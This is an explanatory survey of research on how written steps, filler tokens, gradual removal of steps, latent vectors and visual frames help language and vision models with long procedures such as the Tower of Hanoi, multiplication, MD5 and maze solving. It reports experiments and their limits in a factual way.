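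Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers for each puzzle size from each model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of all the models fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

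Lawsen replied that the experiment had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Models also sometimes stopped on purpose, in one case "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. This shows that the models could write the algorithm, but not that they could have carried out its 32,767 moves themselves.

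The token limit also can't explain the collapse at eight disks, because 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before running out of space, and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. But a model that only stops early should make correct moves until then. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Turning off random sampling for DeepSeek-R1 brought on the collapse slightly sooner.

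Lawsen's criticism of another puzzle, River Crossing, was clearly correct. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original experiment counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves to solve.

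In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four people, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A long solution can therefore be easier to find than a short one if there are fewer ways to go wrong. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current arrangement, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

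Independent errors can't fully explain the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy, a constant error rate per move would give about 66% with eight disks, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost always wrong at that size. Part of the reason may be that a list of moves doesn't record where the disks are. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models usually went straight to the list without writing out the arrangements. They then had to work out the current arrangement from all the earlier moves, which a good scratchpad makes unnecessary.

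### A million correct moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning. Each request contained the general strategy, the last move and the current arrangement of the disks, and the model had to give only the next move and the resulting arrangement. The software then passed that arrangement to a new request. Like an inductive scratchpad, this hides everything from the model except the instructions and the most recent state.

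The error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, in contrast to the collapse in the other experiments. It was on the order of 1 in 1,000, which would still make a million correct moves practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of all the others. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the probability of completing all s steps is

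(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about one in a billion per step, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step.

Voting removes random errors, but it can't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. In two test runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong twice. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one difficult step took 18 rounds of voting. Long answers were more likely to be wrong, with roughly one in ten wrong beyond about 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues threw out overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced shared errors.

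The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a very long procedure if software divides it into small, complete steps. It didn't test whether the model could carry out the procedure on its own, because the researchers supplied the strategy, and the software kept track of the arrangement and counted the votes.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, left more of this work to the model. They had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a 128-bit code over 64 rounds. Changing one bit along the way completely changes the result. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

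Of the 34 runs that produced a code on the main service the researchers used, 21 (62%) were correct. Counting the other 71 runs, which never produced a code, would lower the rate to 20%, though some of those were development runs that the researchers had stopped. The mistakes followed patterns. The most common mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, and seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47.

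The MD5 model's success rate collapsed when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from the context, whereas deleting earlier turns had helped the models that added up numbers. The difference may be that a running total contains everything needed for the next step, while the MD5 model also needs a record of which round it is in and what to do next. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning also had to be in the place where it had appeared during training. When Pai and Xian moved exactly the same text into the model's visible messages, the model still failed, usually within the first 24 calls.

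### Skipped steps and difficult formats

The formula pⁿ assumes that a model attempts every step, but models often don't. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares procedures of 5 and 95 steps and counts how often models carry out exactly the required number. On the longer procedures, this share fell by more than 50 percentage points for two of the models and by much less for the most stable ones. In nearly all the additional failures, the model did too few steps. Even among answers with the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct.

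The way a problem is presented can matter as much as its length. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on text descriptions of mazes, from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 cells, with 50 mazes of each size. One format listed the pairs of connected cells, and the other drew the maze as a grid of characters with a # for each wall. When prompted to think step by step on the smallest mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right path 86% of the time from the list but only 34% from the grid. All the models got worse as the mazes grew.

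Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on almost all the smallest mazes in list form when it answered directly, but solved 78% when the prompt asked for reasoning. The list is probably easier than the grid because it states the possible moves from each cell, while the grid requires the model to work out the neighbouring cells' coordinates and check for walls. A scratchpad divides the route into steps, but each step can still be difficult. The scores may be somewhat too low, because an answer had to match one particular path exactly and many mazes had several routes.

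### Newer models

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.0 Pro, a more recent model, can rearrange stacks of blocks, one of the four types of puzzle in the disputed Apple experiments. The amount of reasoning it writes grows in proportion to the plan's complexity, whereas the 2025 models began to write less when puzzles became too hard. In its reasoning, the model lists which blocks have to move before others and deals with them one after another.

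The models of autumn 2026 still struggle with length on more demanding work. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, fell to about a fifth of their original level when the number of stages rose to 13. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. These scenes are harder than adding numbers or moving disks because the model has to design each stage as well as carry it out, and a longer chain has more parts that must fit together.

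## Do the steps have to be written out, and do they have to be correct?

A scratchpad helps a model in three ways. Each written token allows more computation. The text also stores intermediate results, so later passes can look them up. And during training, the model learns from the worked examples how to split the task into parts. The retraining test on addition removed all the written steps at once, but later experiments have been more selective.

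| What comes before the answer | Extra positions for computation | Readable results | Training on correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scratchpad | yes | yes | yes |
| Meaningless filler, such as dots | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing, after gradual removal of the steps | no | no | yes |
| Vectors that the model feeds back to itself | yes | only as vectors | yes |
| Steps that belong to a different problem | yes | no | no |

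### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested filler on a task called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short codes and has to determine whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three codes add up to 10 in each place, which leaves 0 when the carry is ignored.

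A written solution lists the sums of all pairs, here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The last is the sum of 73 and 27, and adding the code 10 brings it to zero. No pair sum depends on another, so a model can compute them all at the same time if it has enough positions. At each dot, it can combine two codes in one layer and look for a matching third code in the next. It then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

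The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 10 million examples, half with the pair sums written out and half with dots instead. On lists of 12 three-digit codes, the model reached 100% accuracy with only dots before the answer. A model without dots got 66%, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many rounds. On lists of six codes, both models succeeded.

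Pfau and colleagues also checked that the model was using the dots to compute its answer. They froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. In a second task, the filler was a repetition of the question, which is closer to what a language model might write. The model got 93.6% right with this filler, 95.1% with real steps and 78.7% with neither.

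The models learned to use dots only when the training data also contained the pair sums. When the data contained dots but no pair sums, accuracy on lists of 14 codes stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. This fits the theorem on agnostic scratchpads, in which room to write is not enough. Another set of worked examples checked one triple at a time and went on to its second digits only if the first digits added up to zero. In eight of nine runs, models trained on these examples did not learn to use dots, and in the ninth the model hardly needed them. Each step in these examples depends on an earlier result, so they gave the model no parallel method to carry out using the dots.

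Dots can't replace steps that depend on each other. A dot is the same symbol whatever the model has just computed, so it doesn't record the result as a written step would. The result stays in the vector at that position, where only higher layers can use it. Adding more dots lets the model do more work within each layer, but the number of layers still limits how many operations can build on one another.

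Theoretical results support this. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. When the transformer's numbers have constant precision, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) finds that the limit is AC0, and that the same transformers cannot compute everything in AC0 without filler. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that these results hold for several attention types and vector lengths. Filler therefore adds power, but not enough to compose long lists of permutations if TC0 and NC1 are different.

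In 2024, Pfau and colleagues reported that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but some newer models do benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that putting 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that require adding two facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on the same task from 21.1% to 24.1%. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can't use that filler to process the question.

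The choice of filler matters too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 types on multiplication and finds that most badly damage performance when the prompt contains ten examples. Animal names, for instance, made the model write extremely long outputs instead of short answers. Filler had no effect when the model could not solve any of the problems without it.

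OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their pretraining improves, and that some architecture changes also help. Models still depend heavily on written steps for long computations, such as predicting a program's output.

### Removing the steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a model to multiply with a full scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad from the left, a few tokens at a time, while training continued. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. Each number is written with its digits reversed, so the model starts from 2 1 × 4 3.

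| Stage | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore reset part of the training algorithm after each deletion and occasionally removed a few more tokens than planned to prepare the model for the next stage. Deleting twice as many tokens per round worked less well, and so did deleting from the right.

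The table shows the percentage of exactly correct products from GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Written steps | Answers only | Gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

For nine-digit numbers, the full scratchpad has 246 tokens, and the model that no longer wrote it was 11 times as fast. At test time, this model had the same input, layers and output as the one trained on answers only, so the scratchpad helped mainly by showing the model how to do the task. Multiplication suits this method because a model can compute the products of individual digits in parallel and TC0 circuits can add them.

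With 11-digit numbers, the model still had to write out some of the steps, but it got more than 70% right at four times the normal speed. On the GSM8K word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after gradual removal of the steps, and 38% with ordinary training on answers. Word problems vary more than multiplication, so a single hidden procedure is less likely to cover them all.

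### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what gradual removal teaches. They number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers aᵢ and bⱼ. The running sum for digit k of the answer is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from ĉₖ₋₁.

The last digit of the running sum ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits form the next carry. For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four directly and six through the carry.

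A two-layer model trained only on answers soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer model did no better, so a lack of layers was not the problem. With gradual removal, the two-layer model reached 100%.

In the successful model, attention in the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products in the vectors at various positions. To produce each digit of the answer, the second layer collects the relevant products from those positions. The model thus uses the positions of the question and the answer so far as storage, in place of a scratchpad.

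Bai and colleagues then trained a model without any written steps, but added a second penalty to the usual one: the squared error of a linear formula that predicted each running sum ĉₖ from the model's attention outputs. With this penalty, the two-layer model got 99% of the products right. So the guidance doesn't have to be text, but someone still has to know which intermediate quantity is useful. Larger models can also do well without this guidance. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on four-digit multiplication after ordinary fine-tuning.

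*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the problem is written. In a single line of text, digits that have to be combined are far apart. If a grid holds the product of every pair of digits, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This doesn't conflict with the other results, since the grid divides the task into products before the model starts.

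### Vectors in place of words

With dots or gradual removal, the model cannot send a result back to its first layer. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", lets it do so without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) use the last layer's output vector directly as the next input. Training starts with written reasoning, and each stage replaces another written step with one or two of these vectors until no written steps are left.

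The controls in this experiment separate the three kinds of help better than those in most experiments. All the models are versions of GPT-2. ProsQA is a logic test with invented words, in which the model must combine statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" to find which of two conclusions follows. A pause token is a special filler symbol. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

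| Before the answer | Gradual removal of written steps in training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | no | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | no | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens | no | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Vectors | no | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Nothing | yes | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Pause tokens | yes | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Vectors (Coconut) | yes | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Neither pause tokens nor vectors improved on direct answers unless the model had seen the steps during the gradual training. With that training, a model got 21.6% on GSM8K even when it had to answer immediately. Pause tokens added 2.5 points, and feeding the vectors back added another 10, so the model benefited from building on earlier results in word problems. Written reasoning still scored higher, but it took about three times as many tokens.

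On ProsQA, almost all of the gain came from the training. The model that answered immediately got 95.5%, only slightly less than Coconut. Writing out the reasoning hardly helped, because the model often took a wrong path early and then generated a nonexistent link to reach a conclusion.

Hao and colleagues think that the vectors avoid such early choices by holding several possible paths at once. When they made a model switch to words after its first vector, the most likely next concept had a probability of only 33%. When it switched after the second vector, it gave a concept from a different branch a probability of 87%. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically how a simplified two-layer transformer could learn to hold several paths at once.

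Later tests have cast doubt on whether ordinary language models do this. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds signs of it only in models trained from scratch with vectors, while models fine-tuned from an existing language model learned shortcuts instead. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors has little effect on its later reasoning, and concludes that they act largely as placeholders. That conclusion would fit the ProsQA scores, where the model barely needed the vectors, better than the GSM8K scores.

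Researchers have also looked for simpler ways to train such models. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes one called CODI, which skips the stages. The same network solves each problem once with written steps and once with a few vectors, and training makes its internal state just before the answer similar in both cases. The paper also shows that reinforcement learning can train a model that feeds back vectors. The parity models in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* needed no written steps, because training on gradually harder problems led them to develop useful vectors.

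Written steps keep one theoretical advantage over hidden reasoning. Because a model can draw each written word at random, it can try random cases and estimate a quantity that is hard to count exactly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that hidden reasoning lacks this ability but is more efficient on problems that a model can solve in parallel.

### Traces from the wrong maze

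If a model does write its steps, they may not have to be correct. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. The scratchpad was a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. The trace lists each cell that the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes exploring, with both distances.

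The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. They trained a second on the same mazes and paths, but shuffled the traces so that each came from a different maze. They trained a third with paths but no traces. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes with traces in ordinary language. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, though not necessarily the shortest.

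| Model | Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From scratch | mismatched traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | mismatched traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

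The model trained from scratch on mismatched traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the model with mismatched traces scored 95.4% on open caves, while the one with correct traces scored only 62.1%. The gap was smaller but still large when the researchers repeated the training from different random weights. Reinforcement learning on the first type of maze then raised the score to 99.5% for the model with mismatched traces and 89.6% for the one with correct traces.

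Even models trained on correct traces did not always produce valid ones. On mazes that required longer searches than those in training, one such model found a path 16.2% of the time, and only about half of those successes came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve a model's answers without describing how the model found them, and they warn against relying on traces to monitor a model's reasoning.

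It is less clear what the mismatched traces contributed. They may have worked like dots, giving the model thousands of positions at which to work out the real path. The researchers did not compare them with dots of the same length, so the experiment can't confirm this. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. A smaller experiment provides some evidence for this, since models trained on a mixture of correct and mismatched traces did worse than models trained on only one kind.

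The correct traces may also have been too difficult to write. About 36% of the traces from the first model with correct training data had formatting errors, compared with 10% for the model with mismatched data. Models often reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a valid path. A trace that only looks right for some maze is much easier to produce than a correct A* trace, which requires precise bookkeeping over thousands of tokens.

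The form of the answer also matters. A path is a series of moves, and the model can read each move before it writes the next, so the answer works like a scratchpad. The answer to a parity problem is a single bit, and the model has to complete all the steps that depend on one another before writing it. The maze experiment therefore doesn't show that models could learn parity or the cycle task from mismatched steps.

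The results for Qwen3-8B also suggest a larger role for correct steps. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while mismatched traces left it slightly below the model trained on paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because mismatched traces still brought the model far above the 1.3% it scored on the first type of maze before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone also did this. They acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems in pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format, in which case the extra tokens could help little on familiar mazes.

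## Can a vision model learn from intermediate images what it cannot learn directly?

The models trained on mismatched traces read their mazes and wrote their scratchpads as text. Lotfi and colleagues at Apple used images for both the problems and the scratchpads. They published the work in 2024 as *Visual Scratchpads*, then extended it in 2025 and renamed it *Chain-of-Sketch*, their term for a series of drawings that leads from a problem to its answer. The new paper applies the globality degree, which three of its five authors had helped develop for text, to images.

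Their starting point was a problem from *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked whether a simple network could tell a connected figure from one made of separate pieces. A single-layer perceptron adds up weighted evidence from parts of a picture and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that it can't solve this problem, and their result contributed to the first "AI winter", when interest in neural networks collapsed.

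That was a limit on expressivity. Vision transformers have many layers and can compute far more than a perceptron, so the open question for them is learnability.

### Five tasks and their frames

Lotfi and colleagues created five tasks, each with a million training images and two equally common answers.

| Task | Picture | Question | What the frames add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Dots joined by straight lines | Is there one cycle or two? | Colour that spreads from the rightmost dot |
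| Strings | Smooth, tangled curves | Is there one closed string or two? | Colour that spreads along the string from its rightmost anchor point |
| Rectangular maze | A grid of up to 32 × 32 cells | Does a path lead from the blue cell to the red one? | Colour on the cells within reach of the blue cell |
| Circular maze | Rings of cells around a centre | The same | The same |
| Pointer | A digit and rows of small photos | In the row that the digit indicates, is the number of photos of the same kind as the first one odd? | A running result, odd or even |

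Each frame shows the picture with slightly more of the solution filled in. With 24 dots in one cycle, the colour spreads in both directions from the rightmost dot, up to two dots per frame, and reaches the last dot in frame 13. With two cycles of 12 dots, the colouring ends in frame 7 with half the dots still blank, so a single blank dot at the end is enough to show that there are two cycles. In the mazes, the colour advances by up to ten cells per frame, because one cell at a time would take too many frames.

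Suppose the row in the pointer task contains a plane, a car, a plane and a plane. The first frame hides everything outside this row. The next frames show 1, x, 0 and 1 over the photos, where x marks a car. This is the parity scratchpad for 1 0 1 1 in pictures, except that x replaces a result that hasn't changed.

The researchers tried to leave no superficial clues to the answer. To make a maze, they removed walls at random until exactly one path connected each pair of cells. They then added one wall that split the maze into two roughly equal parts. This wall either blocked the path between the blue and red cells or left it open, so mazes with different answers look much alike.

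### Globality in images

The vision transformers in these experiments divide each picture into 14 × 14 patches. Lotfi and colleagues define the globality degree of an image task as the smallest number k for which some k patches satisfy

I(X₁, …, Xₖ; Y) ≥ α.

As in text, I is mutual information and Y is the answer, and α is a chosen threshold. The image version omits the token counts because large patches usually fit together in only one way, like jigsaw pieces, so a full list of them would reveal the whole picture.

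By this measure, recognising a cat from its whiskers is a local task. The cycles task is global, as it is in text, because seeing fewer than half of the lines gives no clue to the answer.

To test the difference, Lotfi and colleagues hid random patches during both training and testing. They started from a large vision transformer already trained on captioned pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the model still performed well with 90% of the patches hidden. On cycles with 12 dots, it failed to learn when 30% or more were hidden.

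The comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast. The model's pretraining probably included many pictures of everyday objects but few drawings of cycles. Hidden patches also cut lines into pieces, so the model has to work out which pieces belong together. In principle, six of the twelve lines can determine the answer, but only if they form a closed loop or one unbroken path.

A second, cleaner test in the same paper used the same pictures as the pointer task, with four photos per row, but asked whether photos of the first kind were in the majority instead of asking about parity. Both questions depend on every photo in the row, but any one photo gives some information about the majority, while even three of the four give none about parity. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters learned the majority question directly, but neither it nor models with 307 and 632 million parameters could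 learn the parity question. Only five cells of the grid matter in each picture (the digit and the four photos), so the barrier appears even when a task involves few objects.

Pretraining didn't remove the barrier either. Given the whole picture, a pretrained model could learn the cycles task with 12 dots, but a model trained from scratch could not. Both failed with more dots.

### Four ways to train the model

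The simplest version predicts the answer directly. The transformer processes the patches together with one extra token, and a final layer turns that token's vector into the answer.

In the single-frame version, the model also has to draw the completed picture, with all the colour in place. Another small output layer turns the patch vectors into pixels, and training penalises the squared difference from the correct pixels. The model produces the answer and the drawing in the same forward pass.

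The third version has a separate output layer for each frame and predicts all the frames at once. If a problem needs fewer frames than the model has output layers, the remaining layers are trained to predict the last frame.

The inductive version works one frame at a time. Given frame fᵢ, the model M predicts three things,

M(fᵢ) = (fᵢ₊₁, y, h),

where fᵢ₊₁ is the next frame, y is the answer and h is a signal to stop. The software feeds the new frame back into the model until it signals a stop or reaches a fixed limit, and then takes the answer from the last step. As with the inductive scratchpad in text, the model sees only the latest state and can't count the steps it has taken.

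Lotfi and colleagues first used teacher forcing. The model learned the tasks fairly well but had trouble continuing from its own slightly inaccurate drawings, especially early in training. So they had the model predict the next frame from a correct one, then predict the frame after that from its own prediction. Training compares both predictions with the correct frames. Using its own frames as inputs makes the model learn faster, though training takes twice as long as for the single-frame version.

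### Which models learned the tasks?

The researchers compared models with about 22, 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. At every size, direct prediction did no better than chance on cycles with 24 dots, strings with 20 anchor points or rectangular mazes of 32 × 32 cells. With a single frame, large enough models learned the cycles and the maze, but none learned the strings. The inductive version learned all three tasks, and did so with smaller models.

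On circular mazes with 16 rings, the single-frame version was nearly perfect with 86 million parameters or more. With 22 million, it scored over 30 percentage points below the inductive version.

Direct prediction has also failed on mazes in other research. *RoSeViT* (2026) reports that two types of vision transformer without recurrence scored 0% on Maze-Hard, a benchmark whose shortest paths have at least 110 steps. The paper attributes this to the paths being longer than the network is deep. But a network using the doubling shortcut for graphs would need only seven rounds. The benchmark also has just 1,000 training mazes, so the networks may have failed at least partly because the task is hard to learn.

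The experiments of Lotfi and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their single-frame model has the same layers as the direct model and also answers after one forward pass, without taking its finished drawing as input. If it can solve the cycles task in that pass, the direct model has enough layers to solve it too. The direct model lacked a training signal that led to the right weights.

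The model never reads the single frame, so the frame works less like a usual scratchpad and more like the extra penalty used to train a two-layer transformer to multiply without written steps. In both cases, training on a useful intermediate quantity was enough for problems of the size seen in training.

### Learning outward from the first dot

It is still surprising that a model can learn to produce the completed drawing. Anyone who has the drawing can immediately read off the answer, so producing it should be at least as hard as answering the question.

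The difference is that a model can get part of the drawing right. Lotfi and colleagues looked at the drawings a model produced at different stages of training on the cycles task. It first learned to colour the rightmost dot, then the two dots connected to it, and then roughly two more at each later stage. Its training examples contained only the finished drawings, so it was not taught this order. The maze models also learned in stages.

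Colouring the first three dots is a local task, because the model only has to find the rightmost dot and follow its two lines. Once it can do this reliably, the next two dots are just as easy to find. Each new dot also reduces the drawing's error a little, whereas if the model were trained on the answer alone, finding only some of the dots would not reduce the error.

Abbe and other researchers had already studied this effect, which they call a staircase, in simpler networks. With bits written as +1 and −1, the time needed to learn the parity x₁x₂⋯xₖ of k out of n bits grows like nᵏ for a constant k. The sum

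x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯xₖ

takes time roughly proportional to n, although it contains the same product. With 100 bits, a network that has to learn x₁x₂ without help must find the right one of 4,950 pairs. If it has already learned x₁ from the first term, there are only 99 candidates for the second bit.

The globality degree can be low for the steps from the problem to the drawing and from the drawing to the answer, yet high for the direct step from the problem to the answer. A low value for the drawing implies only a first success, which the staircase then turns into a full solution.

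### Harder problems than in training

A picture can hold a longer problem without using new positions, unlike a text, so Lotfi and colleagues could add dots or lengthen the paths without making the input larger. All the models in the table were close to perfect on problems like those in training. The last two columns give their accuracy on the harder problems, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Training | Test | Single frame | Inductive |
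|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular maze | Blue and red cells 10 to 30 steps apart | Cells further apart, larger areas to search | 54.4 | 99.8 |
| Circular maze | The same | The same | 63.0 | 96.9 |
| Pointer | 2 to 4 photos per row | 5 photos | 48.6 | 82.2 |
| Cycles | 12 dots | More dots, average | 64.8 | 88.2 |

The inductive model needed at most three frames to reach the red cell in the easier mazes. It could continue for longer in the test because each frame repeats the same operation, spreading the colour by another ten cells. The single-frame model has to do all the spreading in one pass, and it probably learned only as many stages as the training mazes required.

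The results on strings were weaker. Both models did poorly on the longer strings, and the inductive model did better on all the harder sizes except the easiest, where the single-frame model was slightly ahead. On cycles, the inductive model's lead narrowed with the largest models. The researchers suspect that the largest models need more data, and that the inductive version is more prone to memorising because it trains on two frames of each example at every update.

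### Which part of the inductive method matters most?

Unlike the single-frame version, the inductive version takes its own drawings as input, determines when to stop and uses more computation on harder problems. It also trains on more frames. Lotfi and colleagues removed some of these features in turn and tested the models on cycles.

| Version | 12 dots, as in training | More dots |
|---|---|---|
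| Inductive | 99.99% | 88.21% |
| Inductive, trained only on correct frames | 99.91% | 85.15% |
| Inductive, with a fixed number of steps | 99.94% | 80.89% |
| All frames predicted at once | 99.99% | 64.83% |
| Single frame | 99.95% | 64.79% |

Training the model on its own frames and teaching it when to stop each improved it a little. The largest performance gap is between the inductive versions, which use each frame to draw the next, and the version that predicts all frames at once. Both kinds learn from every intermediate picture, but on larger cycles the all-at-once version does no better than a model that learned only from the final drawing.

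The additional frames helped with problems of the same size as those in training. In one comparison, the single-frame version learned the task only with 632 million parameters, while predicting all frames at once also worked with 86 and 307 million. The inductive version succeeded at all four model sizes. However, predicting all frames made training on the large rectangular mazes take about 20 times as long, because it required loading so many target images.

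The comparison doesn't include a model that repeats the same operation but isn't given correct intermediate pictures, so the benefit could come from the pictures or from the repetition alone.

### Repetition without frames

Some older networks are close to that missing control. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) found that networks that run the same layers repeatedly handled larger mazes better than networks without repetition, and improved further with more repetitions. Bansal, Emam and colleagues took this much further in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). They trained convolutional networks, which update each point of a picture from the points around it, on mazes of 9 × 9 cells, each with a picture of the solution but no intermediate steps.

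The networks used at most 30 repetitions in training. When they ran for more repetitions in testing, they solved about 97% of mazes with 59 × 59 cells and 74% of those with 201 × 201 cells. Ordinary networks as deep as 30 repetitions failed completely on the 59 × 59 mazes.

The network received the original maze again at every repetition, and without this it could not solve the larger mazes at all. The researchers also ran the network for a random number of repetitions, then trained it to finish solving the maze from that point. This made it harder for the network to learn operations that worked only at a particular repetition, such as the fifth. Without this training, accuracy on the 59 × 59 mazes was 83%.

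Bansal and colleagues achieved with vectors what the inductive model does with frames. Each repetition has access to the problem and the current state, and the network can't rely on a step count. Correct intermediate pictures are therefore not always necessary. But mazes suit convolutional networks particularly well, because a path always continues in a neighbouring cell, while a line in the cycles task can cross the entire picture. Bansal and colleagues also trained their networks to produce a complete picture of the solution, which is a much more informative target than a yes or no.

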